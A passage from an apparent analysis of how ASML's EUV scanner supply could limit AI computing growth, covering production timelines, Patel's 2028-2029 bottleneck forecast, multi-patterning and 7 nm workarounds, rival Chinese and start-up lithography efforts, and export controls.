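| Advanced packaging | Shorter than for a chip fab, because the process is simpler |
| Power | Varies widely, with many possible sources |
| Memory fab | About two years, plus the time to decide |
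| Logic fab | Two to three years |
| EUV scanner, using existing factories | About two years, including mirrors, assembly and installation |
| EUV scanner, if Zeiss needs a new factory | Four to five years |

Patel gives the figures for data centres and memory fabs, and Wei and Patel agree on those for logic fabs. The scanner estimates are the sum of the production times from earlier sections, plus about six months for transport and installation.

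As long as ASML and Zeiss have enough factory space, a scanner takes about as long to build as the fab it goes into, so a chipmaker that orders its scanners when it starts construction can have both ready at about the same time. TSMC seems to plan this way, since it begins discussing capacity with its customers at least two to three years in advance, according to a call transcribed by SemiWiki.

Scanner supply limits fab expansion when chipmakers start more fabs than ASML's existing factories can equip. Chipmakers could finish the buildings within three years, while ASML and Zeiss might need five to increase production enough to equip them. Many of the fabs started in 2026 will be ready in 2028 or 2029, so scanner shortages could begin to delay the use of finished clean rooms in those years.

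Other chipmaking equipment is also scarce, and a fab can't open without it. A long shortage of machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research is less likely, though, because both companies are expanding quickly and Patel considers their supply chains less complex than ASML's.

Patel thinks power can be expanded faster than chip production because there are so many ways to generate it. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, but he counts 16 suppliers of gas-powered generating equipment, including ship engines and converted aircraft engines. The alternatives cost more to run, but that hardly matters to an AI company because, by his estimate, doubling the cost of power would raise the hourly cost of an Nvidia H100 processor only from $1.40 to about $1.50.

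Patel expects a severe shortage of electricians and plumbers. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, has had about 5,000 people working on it, and at that rate it would take over 400,000 workers to build 100 gigawatts at once. He thinks companies will solve this by building whole sections of data centres in Asian factories.

Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Reuters that power shortages and difficulty financing data centres could reduce demand for ASML's machines. TSMC has sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres, and Wei said in October that the results were good. He has also said that TSMC's wafer supply, rather than power, was holding back AI infrastructure. On the evidence from 2026, chips are the scarcer input, although TSMC has an interest in justifying its record investment.

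### Patel's case for a limit by 2028 or 2029

Patel expects clean-room space to limit AI computing power in 2026 and 2027, and ASML's output to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. Once chipmakers finish their new fabs, they will need machines to fill them, and he thinks EUV scanners will be the hardest to get.

He doubts that ASML can respond quickly, because few people have the skills to make the main modules and suppliers can't train others fast. Even with very aggressive expansion, he expects output to reach only a little over 100 scanners a year by the end of the decade.

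The demand Patel describes adds up to more than his upper limit of 200 gigawatts a year for 2030. Altman wants 52 gigawatts a year, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much. Elon Musk has talked about putting another 100 gigawatts a year into space.

Musk has also proposed a chip factory called TeraFab, with a target of a million wafers a month. At 20 EUV passes per wafer, it would need about 240 to 440 scanners, based on the same two productivity figures used for TSMC. Chipmakers had about 305 low-NA scanners in total at the end of 2025. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two but would need much longer to develop a chip process. TSMC is discussing a partnership with the project and insists on operating any joint fab itself.

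ASML's expansion plans have already weakened one part of Patel's argument. In March he estimated just over 100 machines by 2030, but by July ASML was preparing to build 110 in 2028. The increase surprised Michael Roeg, an analyst at the bank Degroof Petercam, who said, "I wonder where they found this much new capacity," in ChinaTechNews.com's *ASML raises 2026 forecast, expands capacity on AI chip demand* (2026).

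Fouquet generally answers such worries by saying that supply will follow demand, and ASML did raise its plans several times in 2026. He also said in October that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor. But the plans for 2026 and 2027 each rose by only about five machines. Patel thinks ASML should aim for a couple of hundred a year.

Whether he is right about 2028 or 2029 depends mostly on how fast demand for AI chips grows. The earlier estimate that AI uses 22% of EUV scanners counted only American data centres. Patel says the United States has over 70% of AI data centres, so the worldwide share would be about 32%, or somewhat less because many of them use older chips.

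The table shows how AI's share of scanner capacity would change if that capacity grew by 30% a year and newer chips needed the same number of passes per gigawatt.

| Yearly growth in AI demand | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 34% | 37% | 40% | 43% |
| 60% | 32% | 39% | 48% | 60% | 73% |
| 100% | 32% | 49% | 76% | 117% | 179% |

If AI demand doubles every year, AI would need more EUV scanners by 2029 than exist worldwide. The shortage would begin earlier because phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need chips. If those uses keep at least half of the capacity, 60% annual growth in AI demand would be enough to cause a shortage in 2029. At 40% annual growth, AI would still need less than half of the scanners in 2030, and chipmakers would have no general shortage of EUV capacity.

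Patel's dates are therefore plausible if AI demand grows by 60% a year or more. Slower growth, faster scanners, or ways of making chips with fewer EUV passes would delay the limit until the 2030s.

### Do time and caution matter more than price?

Patel's $50 billion data centre depends on $1.2 billion worth of scanners. If ASML doubled their price and the buyer paid the whole increase, the data centre would cost 2.4% more, or about 0.2% more if the increase were spread over ten years of chip production. AI companies could easily afford this, so it seems strange that such a cheap input should limit them.

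One explanation is that TSMC, not the AI companies, buys the scanners, and Patel estimates that EUV accounts for about 28% of the cost of a finished 3 nm wafer. ASML executives signalled in July that they had room to raise prices, while TSMC was resisting, according to *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026). Patel calls ASML one of the most generous companies in the world for not having charged more already.

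Higher prices would do little to raise output in 2027, because Zeiss has already started the mirrors for most of that year's machines. They would mainly affect which chipmakers get scanners. ASML also already has a reason to build more. Its gross margin rose from 54.0% in the second quarter of 2026 to 57.5% in the third, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

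Higher prices could raise output after 2028 if ASML used some of the extra money to pay its smaller suppliers for spare capacity. Otherwise, higher prices would mostly increase ASML's profit.

Patel blames caution throughout the supply chain. When AI companies say they need a certain amount, Nvidia plans for a little less, and its suppliers for less again. Suppose AI companies' plans would require 150 scanners a year, and chipmakers, ASML, the module makers and their parts suppliers each prepare for 10% less than their customers ask for. The parts suppliers would then be ready for only 98:

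150 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 98

None of these companies would have been especially pessimistic, but a third of the requested output would be missing.

The slump after 2022 explains why they do this. A supplier that had prepared for ASML's old goal of 90 low-NA machines a year would have had over half its equipment idle in 2025.

Investors have similar doubts about the AI boom. The day after ASML announced the shortfall, the cost of insuring against defaults by American technology companies reached a record and ASML's shares fell 5%. Menon attributed the shares' lower valuation mainly to doubts about the very high expectations for 2028 and 2029, the years for which suppliers now have to invest.

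Patel suggests that someone could profit from this caution by paying ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten scanners in two years' time. If scanners became scarce, the owner could sell that right to a chipmaker for more. ASML would get an early payment and a clear signal to expand, though Patel doubts it would agree. ASML's down payments provide some of the same benefits without letting speculators into the queue.

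Most of the 2027 shortfall is due to how long production takes, and caution in 2025 made it worse. ASML and its suppliers still have time to expand for 2029 and later if they decide soon. ASML's refusal to accept orders for those years is fair to customers that order late, but it leaves suppliers without firm commitments when they need to start new factories.

### Lithography in AI compute forecasts

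In March 2026, Patel used the number of scanners to estimate how many gigawatts of chips they could make, an unusual starting point for a forecast of AI computing power. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), noted that the supposed main limit had kept changing, from CoWoS (TSMC's method of packaging processors together with memory) a couple of years earlier to power in 2025.

Older forecasts reflect those concerns. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in 2024, examined whether power, chips, data or communication delays between chips would limit the training of larger models. Its analysis of chip supply focused on packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM used in AI processors. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, from the same year, described power as probably the largest supply constraint and chips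 as a smaller one.

This was reasonable in 2024, when AI processors used only a small part of TSMC's advanced capacity. TSMC could make more of them by giving AI companies wafers that would otherwise have gone to phones and PCs, so the total number of scanners hardly mattered. It could not shift packaging capacity in the same way, because few other chips used CoWoS.

By 2026 Nvidia was TSMC's largest customer, and much less capacity was left to shift. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more AI chips in late 2025, TSMC offered at most 5% to 10% more for 2026. A forecast for 2030 can no longer assume that AI companies will get as many wafers as they want.

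The earlier shortages are a reason to be careful with Patel's dates, though. Companies expanded packaging within a few years and found other ways to generate power when the grid was too slow. Patel answers that both were much simpler to expand than EUV scanner production. He thinks chip production might catch up with demand by about 2035.

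## Ways to make advanced chips with fewer new scanners

If ASML can't deliver enough EUV scanners, chipmakers can still make more AI chips by giving AI a larger share of the wafers they already produce, designing processes that need fewer EUV passes, or returning to older machines and older chip generations. Several companies are developing alternatives to ASML's technology, but these probably won't add much capacity before the 2030s.

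### Moving capacity from phones and PCs to AI

Moving capacity to AI chips is the fastest option because the fabs and scanners already exist. A fab can switch from a phone chip to an AI chip by changing the masks if both use the same process. The first AI chips come out a few months later, provided there is enough memory and packaging.

TSMC's 3 nm lines have already gone through much of this shift. According to Patel, Apple used the vast majority of 3 nm capacity in 2025. Apple is now moving its chips to 2 nm, and Nvidia is taking over so much of the 3 nm capacity that few phone chips will probably be left to displace by 2027.

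Moving another 20,000 wafers a month at 3 nm would provide 240,000 a year, enough for about 4.4 gigawatts of Rubin systems at Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. Those systems would also need about 740,000 DRAM wafers, so memory makers would have to make a similar shift.

Chipmakers could also make more AI chips by shifting EUV capacity from other products. By the earlier estimate, AI chips used at most about 32% of all EUV capacity in 2026. Raising that share to 50% would increase the number of AI chips by 56% without new scanners. But if AI demand grew 60% a year and EUV capacity grew 30%, the shift would meet the extra demand for only about two years.

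Part of the reserve is on 2 nm lines, which Patel says so far suit only phone chips. AI companies can compete for those wafers once their designs move to 2 nm.

Moving capacity from phones and PCs to AI chips would mainly hurt people who buy those devices, through higher prices and fewer devices. TSMC may also not want to go that far. Patel says TSMC prefers to give capacity to makers of central processors, because it expects that business to grow more steadily. For example, it would rather make Amazon's Graviton processors than Amazon's Trainium AI chips. A chipmaker that turned away its phone customers would be in trouble if AI demand then fell.

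### Processes with fewer EUV passes

TSMC has already shown that it can save scanner time by simplifying a process. In *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, Patel and Ahmad (2022) put the number of EUV layers at 25 for N3B, the first version of TSMC's 3 nm process, and 19 for the cheaper N3E.

AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* also gives up to 25 for N3B. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the article cites both the investment bank China Renaissance and SemiAnalysis, where Patel and Ahmad published their figures.

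Some layers that took two EUV passes in N3B take one in N3E. Patel and Ahmad list six: the contacts to the transistors, three layers of metal wiring and two layers of connections between them. Saving one pass on each would reduce the total from 25 to 19, which matches the published "layer" counts and suggests that they count passes. TSMC itself mentioned only three critical layers that went from two passes to one, so it may have saved the other three passes differently.

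With 19 passes instead of 25, the same scanners can process 32% more wafers. The saving for a whole AI system is smaller because its memory still needs the same amount of scanner time. Patel's method gives about 3.3 scanners per gigawatt instead of 3.8.

In return, TSMC had to make some structures larger. N3E's cells for SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, are over 5% larger than N3B's and no smaller than those of the 5 nm process. James also reports in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that returning to single patterning gave up some of the density that 3 nm had gained. If chips became 5% larger overall, the gain in chips per scanner would fall from 32% to about 25%.

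Chip designers also had to redo their work, since designs for N3B don't work on N3E. But N3E had fewer defects, and most customers chose it.

N3B entered production in late 2022, and N3E followed in the fourth quarter of 2023, according to AnandTech's *TSMC*. TSMC had started developing N3E well before then. A simpler process would probably have to be in development already to relieve a shortage in 2028.

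Patel's estimate of 3.4 scanners per gigawatt already assumes 20 passes for each 3 nm wafer, so it includes most of this saving. But 2 nm needs more passes than N3E, by Live in the Future's count, and A16 and A14 will rely on multi-patterning, which adds passes. For the next few years, simplification is more likely to slow the increase in passes than to free scanners.

### Replacing EUV with immersion scanners

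Multi-patterning with immersion scanners can replace EUV on fine layers. To make a dense set of parallel lines, for example, a fab might use one mask to print every second line, etch those lines, coat the wafer again, and then use a second mask to print the remaining lines in the gaps.

A rough minimum for the number of exposures is:

exposures per layer = smallest structure in one exposure / width of the lines

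In one exposure, an immersion scanner can at best print lines and gaps about 36 nm wide. TSMC's finest wiring repeats every 40 nm on its 7 nm process and every 28 nm on its 5 nm process, based on figures from Patel and Ahmad. If lines and gaps are equally wide, the lines are 20 and 14 nm wide. Dividing 36 by these widths gives 1.8 and 2.6, so the wiring needs at least two exposures at 7 nm and three at 5 nm. Fabs often need more, because they can't work at the theoretical limit and use extra masks to cut the lines to length.

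Each additional step can also ruin chips. Without EUV, a 7 nm chip needs up to 25 more patterning steps. If each of those 25 steps ruined 0.5% of the chips, 12% fewer would work at the end. At 1% per step, the loss would be 22%.

A chipmaker that replaced one EUV pass with three or four immersion exposures would need 2.1 to 2.8 immersion scanners to do the work of one EUV scanner. This estimate is based on ASML's ratings of 230 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E, an EUV scanner, and 330 for its fastest immersion scanner.

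TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) puts the price of an immersion scanner at nearly $90 million and that of ASML's most advanced EUV systems at more than $200 million. The replacement immersion scanners would therefore cost about $190–250 million, roughly as much as the EUV scanner. The chipmaker would also have to buy more etching and deposition machines and fit them into clean rooms, where space is already scarce.

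ASML plans to make about 40 more immersion scanners in 2027 than in 2026. If chipmakers used all 40 for multi-patterning, they would replace only 14 to 19 EUV scanners. But chipmakers need most of the 40 for ordinary layers, and Zeiss makes the lenses for immersion scanners as well as the optics for EUV. Multi-patterning could help with a few layers in a shortage, but it can't replace a large share of EUV capacity.

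Chinese chipmakers use the method anyway because they cannot get EUV machines. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC is expanding its plants in Beijing for 7 nm and 14 nm chips, and that most Chinese production lines still use ASML or Nikon machines.

China has started to build its own immersion scanners. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines can reportedly print 28 nm chips with a single exposure and 7 nm chips with multi-patterning.

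Aishengna has delivered the first five machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Chipmakers are testing them, so the "mass production" in The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* refers to making the machines, not using them to make chips in volume.

China also still depends on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that delays at Japanese suppliers limited output in 2026. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that China's leading immersion scanner contains Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

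Forecasts for these machines differ widely. The bank UBS expects high-volume production within two to five years, according to TrendForce. Patel guesses that China could build around 100 DUV machines a year by 2030 but calls this "a shot in the dark".

In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) expect large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese scanners only in the mid-2030s. Large-scale chip production is a stricter test than mass production of the scanners, because chipmakers can need years to get good results from a new machine that is already being built in quantity.

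### AI chips on older processes

In the March 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI companies couldn't go back to 7 nm chips, which don't require EUV. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm processor, performs 312 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers. The newer B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion, about three times as many. Part of that gain comes from better design, which engineers could also apply to a new 7 nm chip.

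He guessed that the world's 7 nm capacity is about equal to its 3 nm capacity, which he put at 150,000 wafers a month, and that the 7 nm lines might supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts. The gigawatt estimate looks too high. The lines would produce 1.8 million wafers a year, and one gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 61,000 logic wafers. A year's output would therefore supply about 30 gigawatts at most, and only if every current 7 nm customer gave up its wafers.

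Dylan Patel replied that comparing raw speed was misleading. Nvidia designed its newer chips mainly for calculations with shorter, less precise numbers, which many AI models now use. A new 7 nm chip could adopt some of those design changes, but he thought it would still be much further behind Nvidia's newer chips than the threefold difference suggests.

His main reason was communication between chips. A large AI model runs on many processors at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 160 for one of its models. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second. Between neighbouring chips the speed drops to about one terabyte a second, and between racks of servers to about a tenth of that. A 7 nm chip holds fewer transistors, so the same work needs more chips, and more data must cross the slower connections.

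As evidence, he compared Nvidia's Hopper processors with the newer Blackwell generation on models from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot. When the models had to produce 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second, Blackwell's advantage was about 20-fold, compared with the two- or threefold advantage expected from raw arithmetic performance alone.

The difference between Hopper and Blackwell is good evidence that communication matters, but it only weakly indicates how a new 7 nm chip would perform. Dylan Patel pointed out that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell use the same process generation, so smaller transistors can't explain the difference. Engineers could give a new 7 nm chip some of Blackwell's faster connections. Patel agreed that some improvements would carry over, but said others in Rubin would be impossible on 7 nm.

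Dwarkesh Patel then suggested putting more chips into one package to avoid the slow connections. Huawei already does this with two chips in its Ascend processors, and Tesla's Dojo combined 25 chips in a unit the size of a wafer. But Dojo had no room for high-bandwidth memory, and larger packages are harder to cool.

Dylan Patel added that any packaging improvement would also help 3 nm chips. That is a good reason to prefer 3 nm, but it matters less if there aren't enough 3 nm wafers. AI companies would then have to decide whether a 7 nm chip is better than no additional chip.

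If a 7 nm wafer could do a third as much work as a wafer of the newest chips, 1.8 million of them would be equivalent to about 10 gigawatts of Rubin systems. If it could do only a twentieth as much, they would be equivalent to 1.5 gigawatts. The true value could be anywhere in this range, and would probably be higher for work that doesn't need quick answers.

Even the better result would require far more electricity per calculation. The processors would still need high-bandwidth memory, and DRAM accounts for about 40% of the EUV passes needed to make a gigawatt of Rubin systems. The fabs already exist, so the first chips could arrive in perhaps two or three years, and most of that time would go to design and testing.

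Dylan Patel thinks a severe enough shortage could make this worthwhile. Buyers have already shown they will pay for older processors. He has seen AI companies agree to pay up to $2.40 an hour to rent H100s, a Hopper model that costs about $1.40 an hour to provide, for two or three more years. Keeping such chips in service longer adds computing power without using any scanner time.

### How close are rival machines?

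Turning a prototype that produces EUV light into a machine that a fab can use every day takes years. Low and colleagues count 13 years between ASML's first EUV machines in 2006 and commercial production with EUV in 2019. For the light source alone, the gap was eight years, from 2010 to 2018.

The last column of this table adds 13 years to the date of a complete prototype and eight to that of a light source.

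| Project | Status | Developer's target | Volume use at ASML's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese EUV scanner | Prototype since early 2025, no working chips | Working chips by 2028 | About 2038 |
| Langdao Silex light source | 15-watt prototype shown in October 2026 | Commercial use in three to five years | About 2034 |
| xLight light source | In development | Prototype by 2028 | About 2036 |
| Substrate X-ray machine | Laboratory patterns | Chips by 2028 | No complete machine to count from |
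| Canon nanoimprint | On sale since 2023 | Already a product | Not comparable |

#### China's EUV programme

China's prototype EUV machine is in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), citing a Reuters investigation, reports that former ASML engineers working under false names built it with parts from older ASML machines. The official target is working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

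In October 2026, Richard Yu of Huawei confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). That month the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source that it says contains 90% Chinese components. It delivers 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026).

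A 15-watt light source is far too weak for a fab. With it, a scanner otherwise as good as ASML's NXE:3400C would process about 13 wafers an hour at the usual dose, compared with the NXE:3400C's 135. Tom's Hardware reports that another Chinese group, in Harbin, has reached around 100 watts. ASML's strongest production sources deliver 600 watts.

Most outside experts expect China to take a long time to build its own EUV scanner. UBS considers one unlikely within ten years and compares China's abilities with ASML's in about 2004. Korean specialists are also doubtful, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless.

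Patel is more optimistic about when China will have working EUV machines. He expects them by 2030, followed by years of "production hell" before China can make many of them.

China could develop EUV scanners faster than ASML did because it knows which approaches worked. For example, ASML tried xenon in its light source before switching to tin, and China can skip that step. The Chinese government is also paying for work that private suppliers might consider too risky.

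But ASML could rely on Zeiss and Trumpf, which were already leaders in their fields, while China has to develop comparable suppliers. Low and colleagues also report that Chinese companies have barely started research on EUV photoresists. Their estimate of 2037 to 2039 for large-scale use is reasonable, although it is based on only one company's history.

#### Light from a particle accelerator

The American start-up xLight wants to replace ASML's tin-droplet source with a free-electron laser. A particle accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets, which make them swerve from side to side and give off EUV light. Pipes would carry the light to several ASML scanners in the fab.

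xLight raised $40 million in July 2025 and aims to have a prototype by 2028, according to van Gerven (2025), in *XLight secures $40M to develop EUV light source*. Even if it succeeds, chipmakers will still need a scanner and a set of Zeiss optics for every beam. They could print more wafers with each scanner, but only as fast as its stages can move. A fault in the accelerator could also stop several scanners at once.

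Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on another accelerator source. It would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around, and Tom's Hardware describes it as still an academic project.

#### X-rays and stamps

Substrate, another American start-up, wants to replace the whole scanner with one that uses X-rays, which have an even shorter wavelength than EUV light. It has shown fine patterns made in a laboratory, but not that it can print whole wafers quickly and align dozens of layers, which is what a fab would pay for. Low and colleagues consider Substrate more speculative than xLight. To meet its target of making chips by 2028, it would have to do in three years what took ASML more than ten.

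Canon's nanoimprint machines press a patterned template into liquid resist, like a stamp, and harden the resist with ultraviolet light, so they need neither an EUV source nor Zeiss mirrors. But the template touches the wafer, so a particle or a damaged template can cause the same defect in many chips. Aligning the template is also difficult.

Nanoimprint is better suited to memory than to processors, because memory chips have spare cells that can replace faulty ones. If it replaced a quarter of the EUV passes used to make DRAM, the chips for a gigawatt of AI systems would need about 10% fewer EUV passes in total. No chipmaker is known to use nanoimprint to mass-produce leading-edge DRAM, so that saving is unlikely before the 2030s.

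### How export controls affect who gets scanners

No Chinese chipmaker has received an EUV scanner. The United States pushed the Netherlands to block a sale in 2019, and export controls have prevented any deliveries since.

As long as ASML can sell every scanner it makes, the ban changes who gets them without reducing the total, so lifting it now would worsen the shortage outside China. In April 2026, ASML expected about 20% of its sales that year to go to China (Nenni, 2026, *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI chip demand boosts new orders*). If Chinese companies could buy the same share of its low-NA scanners, they would take 13 of the 65 planned for 2026 and leave 52 for everyone else.

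From 2023 to 2025, however, ASML could have built more EUV scanners than its customers ordered. Chinese orders would probably have raised its output and given Zeiss and other suppliers a reason to expand sooner. The ban may therefore have contributed to the present shortage.

The next dispute is over immersion scanners. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would stop sales of them to five major Chinese companies, including SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. It was still a bill in August 2026, Tom's Hardware reports.

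ASML could probably sell many of those machines elsewhere. Dassen said in April that other customers could absorb some of the lost demand. Those sales would help fabs that are short of immersion scanners, but they wouldn't give them more EUV machines.

The bill would also ban servicing the immersion scanners these companies already own. That could hurt China's 7 nm production sooner than a ban on new sales, because multi-patterning depends on precise alignment and Chinese fabs have no domestic scanner to take over the work. According to Tom's Hardware, the fabs are already preparing by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market.
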